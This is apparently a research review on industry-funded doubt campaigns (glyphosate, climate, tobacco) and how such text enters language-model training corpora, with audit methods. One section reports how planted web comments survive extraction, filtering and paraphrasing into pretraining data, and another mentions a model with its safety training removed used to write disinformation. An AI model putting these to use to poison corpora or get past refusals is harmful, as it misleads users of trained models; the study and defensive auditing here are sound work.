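Kaurov and Oreskes were the first to ask the journal to withdraw the review, in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, retracted it at the end of that year. Nestle (2025) quotes the main reasons in *Better late than never*. The review's conclusions about cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, and its authors had left out other long-term studies that existed in 1999. Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write it without credit, and the company may have paid the listed authors. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgements had appropriately disclosed Monsanto's role. Williams, the only listed author still alive, did not respond to van den Berg. Williams's college looked into the matter in 2017 and found "no evidence" of a breach of its ghostwriting policy.

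Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist and consultant who has worked for Monsanto and Bayer, organised the main defence of the review. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) call the retraction censorship in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, an editorial with 66 authors. Their best argument is that van den Berg identified no error in the review's science. They also say that Monsanto could not have shared the missing studies because they belonged to other companies, and that the review disclosed the omission. Regulators and expert panels who later saw all the studies reached conclusions similar to the review's.

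They also cite the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which concluded in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment of glyphosate. EFSA had considered about 700 references on toxicity in mammals, and only two were reviews that critics had accused Monsanto of ghostwriting. Shaw thinks the 2000 review had more influence than this suggests. A 2016 assessment for New Zealand's environmental regulator cites it, and Shaw infers that it influenced the assessment's finding that glyphosate does not cause cancer. The citation alone doesn't prove this, because the assessor might have reached the same conclusion from the other evidence.

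These arguments defend the review's conclusion better than its authorship. In Undark's interview *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper*, Borgert said he would expect Monsanto employees to have given the authors written summaries of the studies. Asked what it would mean if the three authors had only signed their names, Borgert said the Monsanto scientists "probably should have been authors", but that this would not be ghostwriting, because the acknowledgements named them. Few people who find the review through a citation will check its acknowledgements. In a language model's training data, such citations would mostly show three academics' names and no mention of Monsanto.

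Some of the later support for the review also has links to Monsanto. The editorial relies partly on a 2015 review, led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim, that found no evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. One of that review's named authors worked for Monsanto, and Greim signed the editorial. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Taylor & Francis was investigating claims that Monsanto had ghostwritten both the 2015 review and a 2013 one by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Both reviews appeared in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, whose editor-in-chief, Peter Boogaard, also signed the editorial.

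Kirkland and one of Greim's co-authors deny the claims about the two reviews. Kirkland said he had made a point of ignoring any suggestions from glyphosate manufacturers, and Greim's co-author said they stood by their work. Bayer called the allegations "absurd" and noted that Greim's review had identified its employee openly. Kirkland's denial conflicts with a government memo obtained by the magazine *Mother Jones*. According to *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, the memo shows that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper. The agency kept relying on the paper and did not tell the public.

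### Why glyphosate is a poor test of settled questions

The retraction does not show that the review's conclusion was wrong, because expert bodies disagree about glyphosate and cancer. IARC classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A) in 2015. The EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people, and regulators in the European Union, Canada and Japan have also judged it safe in normal use. They disagree partly because regulators, unlike IARC, also consider how much of a substance people take in. Shaw considers glyphosate a likely human carcinogen, but thinks the amount in food poses a negligible risk and that farm workers face a significantly greater one.

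The underlying question is unsettled, so it is right for a model to hedge, as with atrazine. The case does show one way company text got into reference works, and those works misled readers about the review's independence.

Accidental errors can spread in similar ways. Retraction Watch's 2025 article understates IARC's verdict as "possibly carcinogenic", the wording for the weaker Group 2B. Nestle quotes the sentence without correcting it, and Shaw makes the same mistake. There is no sign that a company paid for any of these pages, but someone who found the error in a training corpus could easily mistake it for the trace of a campaign.

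The journal's record on tobacco comes closer to a settled question. Kaurov and Oreskes cite a 2017 analysis of the papers on tobacco or nicotine that the journal published between January 2013 and June 2015. It found that 96% had authors with ties to the tobacco industry and none reached negative conclusions. The journal has since changed editors and no longer considers manuscripts supported by tobacco companies. The analysis shows a strong bias in the papers' authorship and conclusions, but it does not show that any of them disputed the link between smoking and cancer.

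### Counting contrarian claims

In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) measured far more text than tracing citations one document at a time would allow. Their software collected 255,449 documents, totaling 174 million words and dating from 1998 to 2020, from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs known for contrarian claims about climate change. The project is called CARDS, short for Computer-Assisted Recognition of Denial and Skepticism.

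The team first read thousands of paragraphs and sorted the claims into five categories, with 27 sub-claims and 49 narrower ones below them.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Global warming is not happening | Ice and snow cover are not melting |
| 2. Humans are not causing it | The warming is part of a natural cycle |
| 3. The impacts are not bad | Carbon dioxide is plant food |
| 4. Solutions won't work | Climate policies harm the economy |
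| 5. Climate science and the climate movement are unreliable | Scientists and activists are alarmist |

People trained in climate science then labelled a sample of 87,178 paragraphs, and the team used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier found contrarian claims in 515,005 of about 4.6 million paragraphs, or 11%.

Think tanks mostly argued against climate policies or attacked the credibility of scientists and activists. They gave the two about equal space at first, but focused more on policy after 2008. In the second quarter of 2009, when the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that climate policies are harmful. Accusations of bias, alarmism and corruption began to rise in 2005 and peaked after someone stole and published climate scientists' emails in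 late 2009. Direct challenges to climate models, data and the scientific consensus were also common, at roughly 10% of claims.

The blogs gave most space to attacks on science and scientists. They were also much more likely than the think tanks to deny that the climate is warming, that humans are responsible or that the effects are bad. In both groups, these denials held steady or declined as a share of all claims.

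The IPCC states human-caused warming as a fact, so claims in the first two categories contradict a settled finding. There is no comparable expert grade for whether a carbon tax would hurt the economy. Most of the half-million paragraphs therefore bear on settled questions only indirectly. The indirect effect could still be large, since text that calls climate scientists corrupt might lower a model's confidence in all their findings, but Coan and colleagues did not test this.

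Some of the claims are also true. Coan and colleagues point out that it may well be cold somewhere on a given day, and that saying so is contrarian only when used as an argument against global warming. A few claims on their list, such as that carbon capture and storage is unproven, are common among people who accept mainstream climate science.

A classifier that works well on these think-tank sites and blogs could fail on the open web, where contrarian claims are much rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it catches 80% of contrarian paragraphs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of 1,000 paragraphs from these sites, about 110 would be contrarian. The classifier would flag 88 of those and about 9 others, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. If only one paragraph in 10,000 of a general web crawl were contrarian, a million paragraphs would include 100 contrarian ones. The classifier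 would flag 80 of those and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

A classifier cannot tell who paid for a claim either. For that, Coan and colleagues used separate records of think-tank funding from 2003 to 2010, which covered 14 of their 20 think tanks. They looked at how much of each one's money came from ten key conservative donors. For every extra 10 percentage points from these donors, a think tank's claims were:

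- about 4 points more likely to attack science or the climate movement (category 5)
- about 2 points more likely to deny warming, its human causes or its harms (categories 1–3)
- about 6 points less likely to attack climate solutions (category 4)

All three figures are shares of the same total, so their changes add up to zero and reflect what kinds of claims the think tanks made, not how many. With only 14 think tanks, one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the result. Two of the ten donors, Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, pass on money from anonymous people, so even these records often cannot show whether a company was behind a grant.

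### Newer ways to find the claims

CARDS can find only the claims on its list, and campaigns develop new ones. Two later datasets cover other kinds of text. The first, from 2024, contains social media advertisements by oil and gas companies, sorted into seven themes such as clean energy leadership and corporate community engagement. Every advertisement's sponsor is known, which is a great advantage over CARDS, but themes like these concern a company's image more than any scientific finding. The second, from 2025, labels the narratives in news articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine.

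*Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) uses all three datasets to test a search tool that needs no fixed list. An analyst describes a story, such as "CO₂ is plant food", and the tool ranks texts by how well they match it. This is harder than an ordinary search because writers can tell the same story in different words. One might call carbon dioxide vital to all life on Earth, while another might argue at length that it has been good for trees in the Amazon.

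SpecFi, a tool for finding texts that tell a particular story, first has a language model write ten invented passages that tell it. It turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then looks for real texts with similar vectors. The version that performed best on the CARDS data used a writing model whose safety training had been removed, because ordinary models may refuse to write disinformation.

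The team scored each method by mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every matching text ranks above every non-matching one. On 2,904 texts from CARDS, a standard keyword search scored 0.08, comparing vectors without the invented passages scored 0.299, and the best version of SpecFi scored 0.494. The benefit was smaller on the oil and gas advertisements, where SpecFi scored 0.519 and the plain vector comparison 0.499. On the news articles, a very small set, SpecFi did worse than the plain vector comparison.

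Judging by the keyword score, searching a training corpus for a campaign's set phrases would probably miss most of the passages that tell the same story, so the count would be far too low. SpecFi is much better, but it still ranks many irrelevant texts above relevant ones.

### ExxonMobil's papers and advertisements

Readers can tell who paid for a signed advertisement. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's signed advertisements with the company's other writing. They read 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 72 peer-reviewed papers, 32 internal documents, 47 other publications and 36 advertisements that ran in the *New York Times* in the style of opinion columns. They recorded each document's position on whether climate change was real and caused by humans, allowing for doubts that were reasonable at the time.

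"Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)" found that 83% of the company's peer-reviewed papers and 80% of its internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change, but only 12% of its advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt. Types of document that were more accessible to the public tended to express more doubt.

One objection is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Many of the advertisements were Mobil's, while much of the research was Exxon's, so the comparison might show two companies disagreeing instead of one misleading the public. Supran and Oreskes largely answered this in 2020 with more documents. They found that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research while running advertisements that challenged it, that Exxon had also expressed doubt in public, and that the merged company continued to do so.

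Their method gives stronger evidence of manufactured doubt than a classifier can, because it identifies the sponsor and shows what its own scientists were writing. But it requires internal papers and people to read every document. It is also weak evidence of how much manufactured doubt a training corpus contains. The claims in thirty-six newspaper advertisements would be a tiny part of any corpus unless many other writers repeated them.

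### Funded and unfunded groups

For *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), the sociologist Justin Farrell collected 40,785 texts, with more than 39 million words, produced between 1993 and 2013 by a network of 164 organisations opposed to mainstream climate science or policy. He compared groups that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations with groups that had not. The Koch family's fortune comes largely from oil refining and chemicals.

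To compare so many texts, Farrell used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The model estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic, and whether that share varies with the year and the group's funding. Farrell found that groups with corporate funding were more likely to produce texts meant to polarise opinion on climate change. They also wrote about different themes from the other groups, and these differences changed over time.

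A topic model identifies the subject of a text but not the position it takes. An article defending temperature records may use much the same words as one attacking them. This limitation matters less in Farrell's study, where nearly all the texts come from one side, but it would be a serious problem in a general training corpus.

Farrell concludes that corporate funding influences what the groups write. That is plausible, but companies may also choose to fund groups whose writing they already like. Comparing each group's output before and after its first grant would help separate the two explanations. Some supposedly unfunded groups may also have received corporate money through anonymous channels such as Donors Trust, so the real difference between funded and unfunded groups could be larger than Farrell measured.

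## How much of this text reaches training data

Nobody appears to have published an audit of industry-funded text in a training corpus. Such an audit would count how many pages from company-funded sites a crawler copied (the second link in the causal chain) and how many of those got through deduplication and filtering (the third). Researchers have made partial counts for state propaganda, news sites of differing quality and political opinion. These counts make it likely that some industry text reaches training data, but they put only loose limits on how much.

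### Domain counts in C4

In 2023 the *Washington Post* ranked the websites in C4, a corpus made from one 2019 web crawl. According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*, Google Patents was the largest source, with 0.46% of all tokens, followed by Wikipedia with 0.19%. The Russian state broadcaster RT and the right-wing news site Breitbart were in the top 200. Gizmodo's article mentions no trade association or industry-funded think tank.

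A list of the biggest sites would probably miss industry-funded groups. On the journalism site Storybench, the *Post*'s journalists explain that they started with the top 1,000 domains, found that these held only 8% of the tokens, and moved on to all 15.7 million. They also published a tool that looks up any domain. The programmer Simon Willison used it to find that his blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens, or about 0.0001% of the corpus, as he reports in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*. Anyone could have looked up the Marshall Institute or the Competitive Enterprise Institute, but nobody seems to have published a list of the results for industry-funded groups.

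A rough upper estimate is still possible for climate. The 53 think-tank sites and blogs that Coan and colleagues collected contained 174 million words, or about 230 million tokens at four tokens to every three words. If C4 included all of that text, the sites would make up about 0.15% of the corpus's 156 billion tokens. Their real share is probably much lower, because a single crawl misses many pages and C4's filters removed most of the crawled text. Copies of the same articles on other sites would add to the total.

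A share of the whole corpus can also be misleading. A model learns about climate change mostly from text about climate change, and most of C4 is about other things. If 1% of C4 discussed the climate (an invented figure), 0.15% of the corpus would be 15% of the relevant text. An audit should therefore measure paid text as a share of the text on the same question.

### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

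*Pravda in the pipeline* comes closest to the missing audit. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published it in April 2026. The lab searched Common Crawl for Russian and Chinese propaganda. It then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest word for word.

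| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Completed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| English-language site of Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable, since most articles are newer than the model |
| An RT article on supposed US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
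| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without any article text | No |
| Paid press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | One almost word for word, plus phone numbers and addresses from others |

The two Glassbridge results differ because of how the web pages were built. Common Crawl saves a page's raw code without running its scripts. Glassbridge's articles load only when a browser runs a script, so the crawler saved empty pages. The press releases were in the code itself, so the crawler saved their text. Whether a think tank's articles reach a corpus could likewise depend on how its site happens to be built.

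The press releases are the closest match to industry text. The release the model completed came from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and advertised a documentary about the Iraq War. Companies send announcements through similar services, so a corporate release could plausibly reach training data the same way. This is only one example, though, and the lab doesn't say how many releases it tried.

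A successful completion is good evidence that the text was in the model's training data, although the copy may have come from another site. A failed completion is much weaker evidence that the text was absent. Models tend to memorise passages that are repeated many times in their training data, and they can learn a claim from a hundred differently worded articles without memorising any of them. The lab infers from the Doppelgänger result that a page in Common Crawl does not necessarily reach a model. That is true, since Meta filters its data, but the result doesn't show whether Meta removed those 10,000 pages or the model trained on them and memorised none. The test could also miss campaigns that reword one doubt many times.

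The lab also predicts, too confidently, that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly skew" future models on topics of interest to Russian foreign policy. Forty thousand pages is very little in an archive that adds roughly 2 billion pieces of content with each monthly release, and the lab could not test a model trained on the articles. The prediction is most plausible for obscure stories that few other outlets cover. Manufactured doubt about smoking and climate change is less likely to skew models, because it competes with a great deal of accurate text.

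### From crawled page to finished corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely it is that text from an outside party, added to a web page, ends up in a training corpus. Their main case was reader comments. They multiplied three probabilities, each conditional on the one before:

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

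The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in a late-2025 crawl, 3.4% of which had comments. For the second, the team put test comments into saved copies of such pages and ran the software that extracts text for Dolma 3, a newer version of the Dolma corpus. The software kept 71.9% of the test comments. The third figure combines three filters; deduplication made no difference. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left.

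The result, 0.13% of Common Crawl documents, is the share of crawled pages that would carry an outsider's comment into the corpus if every page with comments had one. It does not measure how much planted text the archive contains. Graf and colleagues point out that it exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first is a share of raw crawled pages and the second is a share of a filtered corpus.

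For think tank articles, the method is more useful than the number. A think tank controls its own site, so the first factor doesn't apply. Extraction software is designed to keep a page's main text, so the second factor should be close to 1. At the 5.5% pass rate for comments, 550 of 10,000 crawled articles would then reach the corpus. But the English-language filter removed more than half of the pages that reached it, and it would remove hardly any from an American think tank. Without that loss, the other two filters would pass about 13.6%, or 1,360 articles. These are guesses based on a single set of filters, and a real count could easily replace them.

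Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested what survives this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase documents, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2%, and instructions repeated word for word in 1.0%. Rewriting therefore removes artificial text far better than ordinary claims, and manufactured doubt consists of ordinary prose.

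The effect of paraphrasing on a hedge is harder to predict. A paraphrase might drop "some scientists say" and leave a flat denial, or it might drop the doubt and keep the finding. Rewriting in an encyclopaedia's style could also remove the tone that marks a text as a press release, making the source harder for a model to detect. Graf and colleagues tested neither possibility.

They also looked at automated advertising, which ad networks insert when a page loads. They found no advertising text in more than a million ad slots on 330,567 crawled pages. When they reloaded 10,000 pages with the scripts running, a few slots contained text, but none of it came from an advertiser. They excluded sponsored articles, which the publisher puts on the page like any other content. Sponsored articles are more relevant to manufactured doubt, since ExxonMobil's newspaper advertisements took the form of opinion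 columns. If a newspaper hosts such a column online as ordinary text, a crawler has no obvious reason to skip it.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, describes filters meant to keep out Russian state propaganda. The model's developers removed pages hosted on a list of unwanted domains and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this. If they are right, developers have so far screened industry-funded text only with general-purpose filters.

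### Which sites let crawlers in

Websites can use a robots.txt file to ask specific crawlers not to copy some or all of their pages. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier studies found that the large AI companies' crawlers mostly comply.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites completely barred at least one AI crawler. In September 2023, only 23% of the reputable sites had done so. Corpora made from Common Crawl depend on Common Crawl's own crawler, which 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites barred in May 2025.

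Losing accurate pages could raise the share of misleading ones in training data even if nobody publishes more misleading pages. Suppose, hypothetically, that a crawl has 90 accurate pages on a question and 10 misleading ones. If half of the accurate pages become unavailable and all of the misleading ones stay, the misleading share rises from 10% to about 18%.

The gap in actual access between reputable and misinformation sites may be smaller than the gap in their robots.txt rules. Some sites refuse to serve pages to crawlers that identify themselves, whatever their robots.txt file says. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites appeared to block them. For another crawler name linked to Anthropic, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

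In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined FineWeb, a filtered English corpus made from Common Crawl. News outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of its tokens in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release. They do not claim that websites' bans on crawlers caused the fall, and two releases can differ for other reasons. The fall also did not show up in a general measure of quality, the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, which rose slightly from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

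A ban doesn't delete what Common Crawl has already saved. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, came from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. A developer who trains on older crawls still has that text, so the bans have the most effect on text about recent events and new research.

Both studies used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that judges news sources by their accuracy and political slant, so neither has a list of industry groups. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their misinformation group from the sites it labels as questionable or as conspiracy and pseudoscience. Those labels may not cover a trade association, a company's own site or a well-edited think tank. Groups that want a wide readership probably leave their pages open to crawlers, but that is a guess. Reading the robots.txt files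 of the 164 organisations in Farrell's 2016 study could test it in an afternoon.

### Opinions on environmental policy in open corpora

Counting sites does not show what their pages argue. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples of documents from training corpora and classified them. One of their eight policy issues was environmental protection, which they defined as climate action, green energy and the regulation of emissions.

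In their sample of RefinedWeb, a corpus made from Common Crawl, 839 documents supported environmental protection and 217 opposed it. In the Pile, an older mixed corpus, the counts were 1,061 and 313. They turned such counts into a score that runs from −1 to 1:

$$S = \frac{\text{support} - \text{oppose}}{\text{support} + \text{oppose}}$$

RefinedWeb scores 0.59 and the Pile 0.54. A language model did the classifying, and about a fifth of its labels on this issue were wrong in a test, but that error rate is probably too low to reverse a ratio of more than three to one.

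These counts are evidence that doubt does not dominate training data about the climate. They cover policy, which the think tanks in CARDS wrote against more than they did the basic science, so their text should show up here. Opposing documents were still outnumbered, but they made up a fifth or more of those that took a side, and a minority of that size could lower a model's confidence without changing its answer.

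These labels don't show whether a document accepts that the planet is warming. A think-tank report that accepts the science but attacks a carbon tax counts as opposition, while a plain account of the greenhouse effect counts as neutral. Ceron and colleagues also did not record who wrote or paid for any document, so the 217 opposing documents in RefinedWeb may include company-funded essays, angry blog posts and sincere economic arguments.

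They then compared the corpora with models trained on them. They gave each model 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in 72 versions and 30 times per version, and scored its answers on the same eight issues. Across seven model-corpus pairs, the correlation between corpus and model scores averaged r = 0.88 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

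Each of those correlations is calculated from eight points, one per issue, regardless of how many documents and answers were used to produce each point. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert r to $z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For r = 0.88 and n = 8, the 95% interval is $1.38 \pm 1.96 \times 0.45$, or 0.46 to 0.98 after converting back to r. Ceron and colleagues report the same interval for the model Falcon2 and its corpus, RefinedWeb. The true correlation could be moderate or nearly perfect. For Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93 and includes zero, partly because the model gave many unusable answers.

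On average, the corpora support the four policies associated with the left and oppose the four associated with the right. A model that supported the first four equally and opposed the other four equally, however one-sided the text on each issue was, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, based on the corpus's document counts. That is higher than Falcon2's correlation. The correlation therefore shows that the data and the models lean the same way, but it is very weak evidence of whether a model picks up the balance of text on a particular issue, which is what manufactured doubt would have to change.

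The result from Ceron and colleagues also does not show that a model got its opinions from its own corpus. The four early-training corpora they studied have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's opinions would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. They say that their result is an association and does not establish cause.

### How to audit industry-funded text

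Most of what a proper audit needs already exists. It would start by using company giving reports, tax filings and court records to list funded organisations and their websites, with funders and dates. *The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy* (Farrell, 2019) has already applied automated text analysis to climate misinformation in that setting. For comparison, the list should include similar groups with no known corporate funding. It also needs the titles of individual papers, because a list of think-tank domains would miss journal articles such as the glyphosate review.

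Common Crawl has a public index, going back years, that shows which pages of a site it captured in each crawl. The auditors would count the captures and open a sample to check that they contain articles, since the Glassbridge pages were in the archive but empty.

Next they would run the pages through the published tools for an open corpus such as Dolma 3 and count what remains after each step: extraction, deduplication and each filter. The count before deduplication matters because these sites copy from one another. In a collection of anti-science websites that *The discourses of climate change denialism* examines, nearly 27% of the texts on climate change were reproduced from other sites. To learn whether the filters favour paid text, the auditors would compare its survival rate with that of ordinary pages on the same subject:

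$$R = \frac{\text{paid pages kept} \,/\, \text{paid pages crawled}}{\text{ordinary pages kept} \,/\, \text{ordinary pages crawled}}$$

If the filters kept 1,500 of 10,000 paid pages and 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary pages on a subject, the ratio of the two retention rates (R) would be 1.5. Paid pages would then make up a larger share of the pages on that subject after filtering than before.

Counting by domain misses claims that spread to other sites, so the audit also needs a classifier. The one that Coan and colleagues built would produce mostly false alarms on a whole web crawl, but auditors could lower the share of false alarms by first selecting documents on the right subject. Suppose again that the classifier flags 80% of contrarian texts and 1% of the others. If 5% of the selected documents were contrarian, it would correctly flag 40 out of every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 10, so about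 four in five flags would be correct.

General-purpose language models may not identify this text well. Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models* describes a test of 16 of them against a model retrained on about 26,000 labelled paragraphs from CARDS. With any classifier, people would have to manually check a sample of the pages it flags and separate those that make a claim from those that quote it to refute it.

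Finally, the auditors need subjects for comparison, because people also doubt settled findings without being paid to. A good match for smoking and lung cancer would be another cause of cancer in IARC's Group 1 that no industry is known to have disputed, such as the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. The texts on the two subjects should be of similar kinds, from similar years and for similar readers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 6% of the documents on smoking cast doubt on the link to cancer and 2% of those on the bacterium did. The difference of 4 percentage points would be a rough estimate of what the campaign added. Millions of smokers also have their own reasons to doubt the link, so several pairs of subjects would be better than one.

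These methods work only for corpora that outsiders can inspect. For closed models, auditors would have to test whether particular documents were in the training data, using a more sensitive test than whether the model can complete them word for word. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) presents such a method, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters whose training data is public, so the results could be checked. Auditors would need copies of the documents to use it, and the tobacco archives already provide them.

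## What theory predicts a learner will take from planted doubt

Even a full count of the paid text in a corpus would not tell us what a model learns from it, which is the fourth link in the causal chain. Philosophers of science have worked out how far a careful reader can be misled when a propagandist selects some of the evidence. The mathematics of training gives a simpler answer for a program that only predicts text, but that answer probably fails for the best-known questions.

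### Selective sharing

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated a community of scientists who compare two options, such as an old and a new medical treatment. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works more often, but at first the scientists know only that its success rate is either a little above half or the same amount below. In each round, every scientist who thinks B is better tries it on a fixed number of patients and shares the result with some or all of the others. The scientists then revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

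The policy makers in the simulation do no research. They start out doubting B, and they learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that make B look worse than A. These results all come from genuine studies, like the ones in the tobacco industry's pamphlets of the 1950s.

How much material the propagandist has depends on the size of the studies. If B truly works 60% of the time, the chance that a study of $n$ patients (with $n$ even) shows success in half of them or fewer is

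$$P\left(X \le \tfrac{n}{2}\right) = \sum_{i=0}^{n/2} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.6^{\,i}\, 0.4^{\,n-i}$$

This is about 37% for ten patients and about 3% for a hundred. These figures include exact ties, which favour neither treatment. Without ties, they are 17% and 2%.

Even a reader who updates correctly can be misled. Suppose a policy maker knows that treatment B's success rate is either 60% or 40%, and it is in fact 60%. Each success multiplies the odds that B is the better treatment by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Twenty scientists treat ten patients each, and the policy maker, who starts at even odds, hears from three of them. If those three get average results, they report six more successes than failures, which multiplies the odds by $1.5^6$, or about 11. On average, about 3.3 of the twenty studies have more failures than successes. The propagandist passes these on, and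 their combined excess of about 9.4 failures divides the odds by about 45. The policy maker's confidence in B falls from 50% to about 20%. If the policy maker had heard from all twenty scientists as well as the propagandist, they would have been almost certain that B is better.

The simulations showed the same pattern. Under many settings, the policy makers became nearly certain that A was better while the scientists agreed on B. Larger studies, a larger difference between the treatments and contact with more scientists protected the policy makers. Adding scientists often meant that policy makers who still heard from only a few were misled more, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues accept that modelling alone can show only that the tobacco industry's campaign could have worked this way.

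In the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, a policy maker could receive the same study from a scientist and from the propagandist, and count it twice. Removing this double counting reduced the propagandist's influence, most of all over policy makers who heard from many scientists. Training on a large corpus is more like hearing from nearly every scientist than from three. This suggests that a campaign affects a language model less by hiding good studies than by repeating weak ones in many differently worded articles. Hiding could still matter where the good studies are behind paywalls or on sites that bar crawlers.

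In a second version, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only the misleading ones, so the best plan is to make each study as small as possible. With 1,000 patients and a true success rate of 60%, a thousand one-patient studies would produce about 400 failures that the propagandist could publish, while a single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B. Weatherall and colleagues consider passing on other people's results better than running new studies in many cases, because it costs less and is harder to detect.

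Doubt can also spread without a propagandist. In a third version, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one result favouring each treatment in every round, and reuses an old result when one side has nothing new. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the average result in favour of B is stronger than the average result against it. But they never moved faster than when the journalist picked two results at random, and under many settings they moved more slowly. Articles with this kind of false balance would enter a corpus as ordinary journalism and could not be traced to a funder.

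### Industrial selection

A company can also change the evidence by choosing whom to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the late 1970s some cardiologists, including Bernard Lown's group at Harvard, judged these drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the second group. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled the contracts. A large trial, reported in 1989, found that the drugs raised the risk of death. Estimates of the number of people they killed range from tens to hundreds of thousands.

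Morganroth held the same views before and after taking industry money. The money let researchers like Morganroth publish more and train more students, and their method became standard.

Holman and Bruner tested this explanation in a simulation of 20 researchers in which leaving patients untreated succeeds 50% of the time and giving them the drug succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher's method makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look better, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of the most productive researchers. The funding made the community less likely to settle on the right answer, although it didn't change any researcher's method or honesty. It had no effect when all the researchers used equally accurate methods. A public funder that rewarded productivity made the bias worse, because the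 researchers the company favoured were already more productive thanks to its money. A public funder that ignored company-funded trials reduced the bias.

This suggests a way to resolve the dispute over the sugar industry's payment to Harvard researchers. Historians have argued that the researchers already blamed fat for heart disease, and Zócalo Public Square replies that funding people who already agree with you is a form of influence. Even if the payment didn't change a sentence of the review, it could have increased the amount of published text that blamed fat, and the amount is what matters for a training corpus.

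Some of the text from such funding is true and valuable. The tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work helped establish that asbestos causes lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues point out that the industry could use this finding to distract from smoking. A developer who filtered out false or badly argued documents would rightly keep Hueper's papers. Removing everything the industry paid for would make a model worse informed about asbestos.

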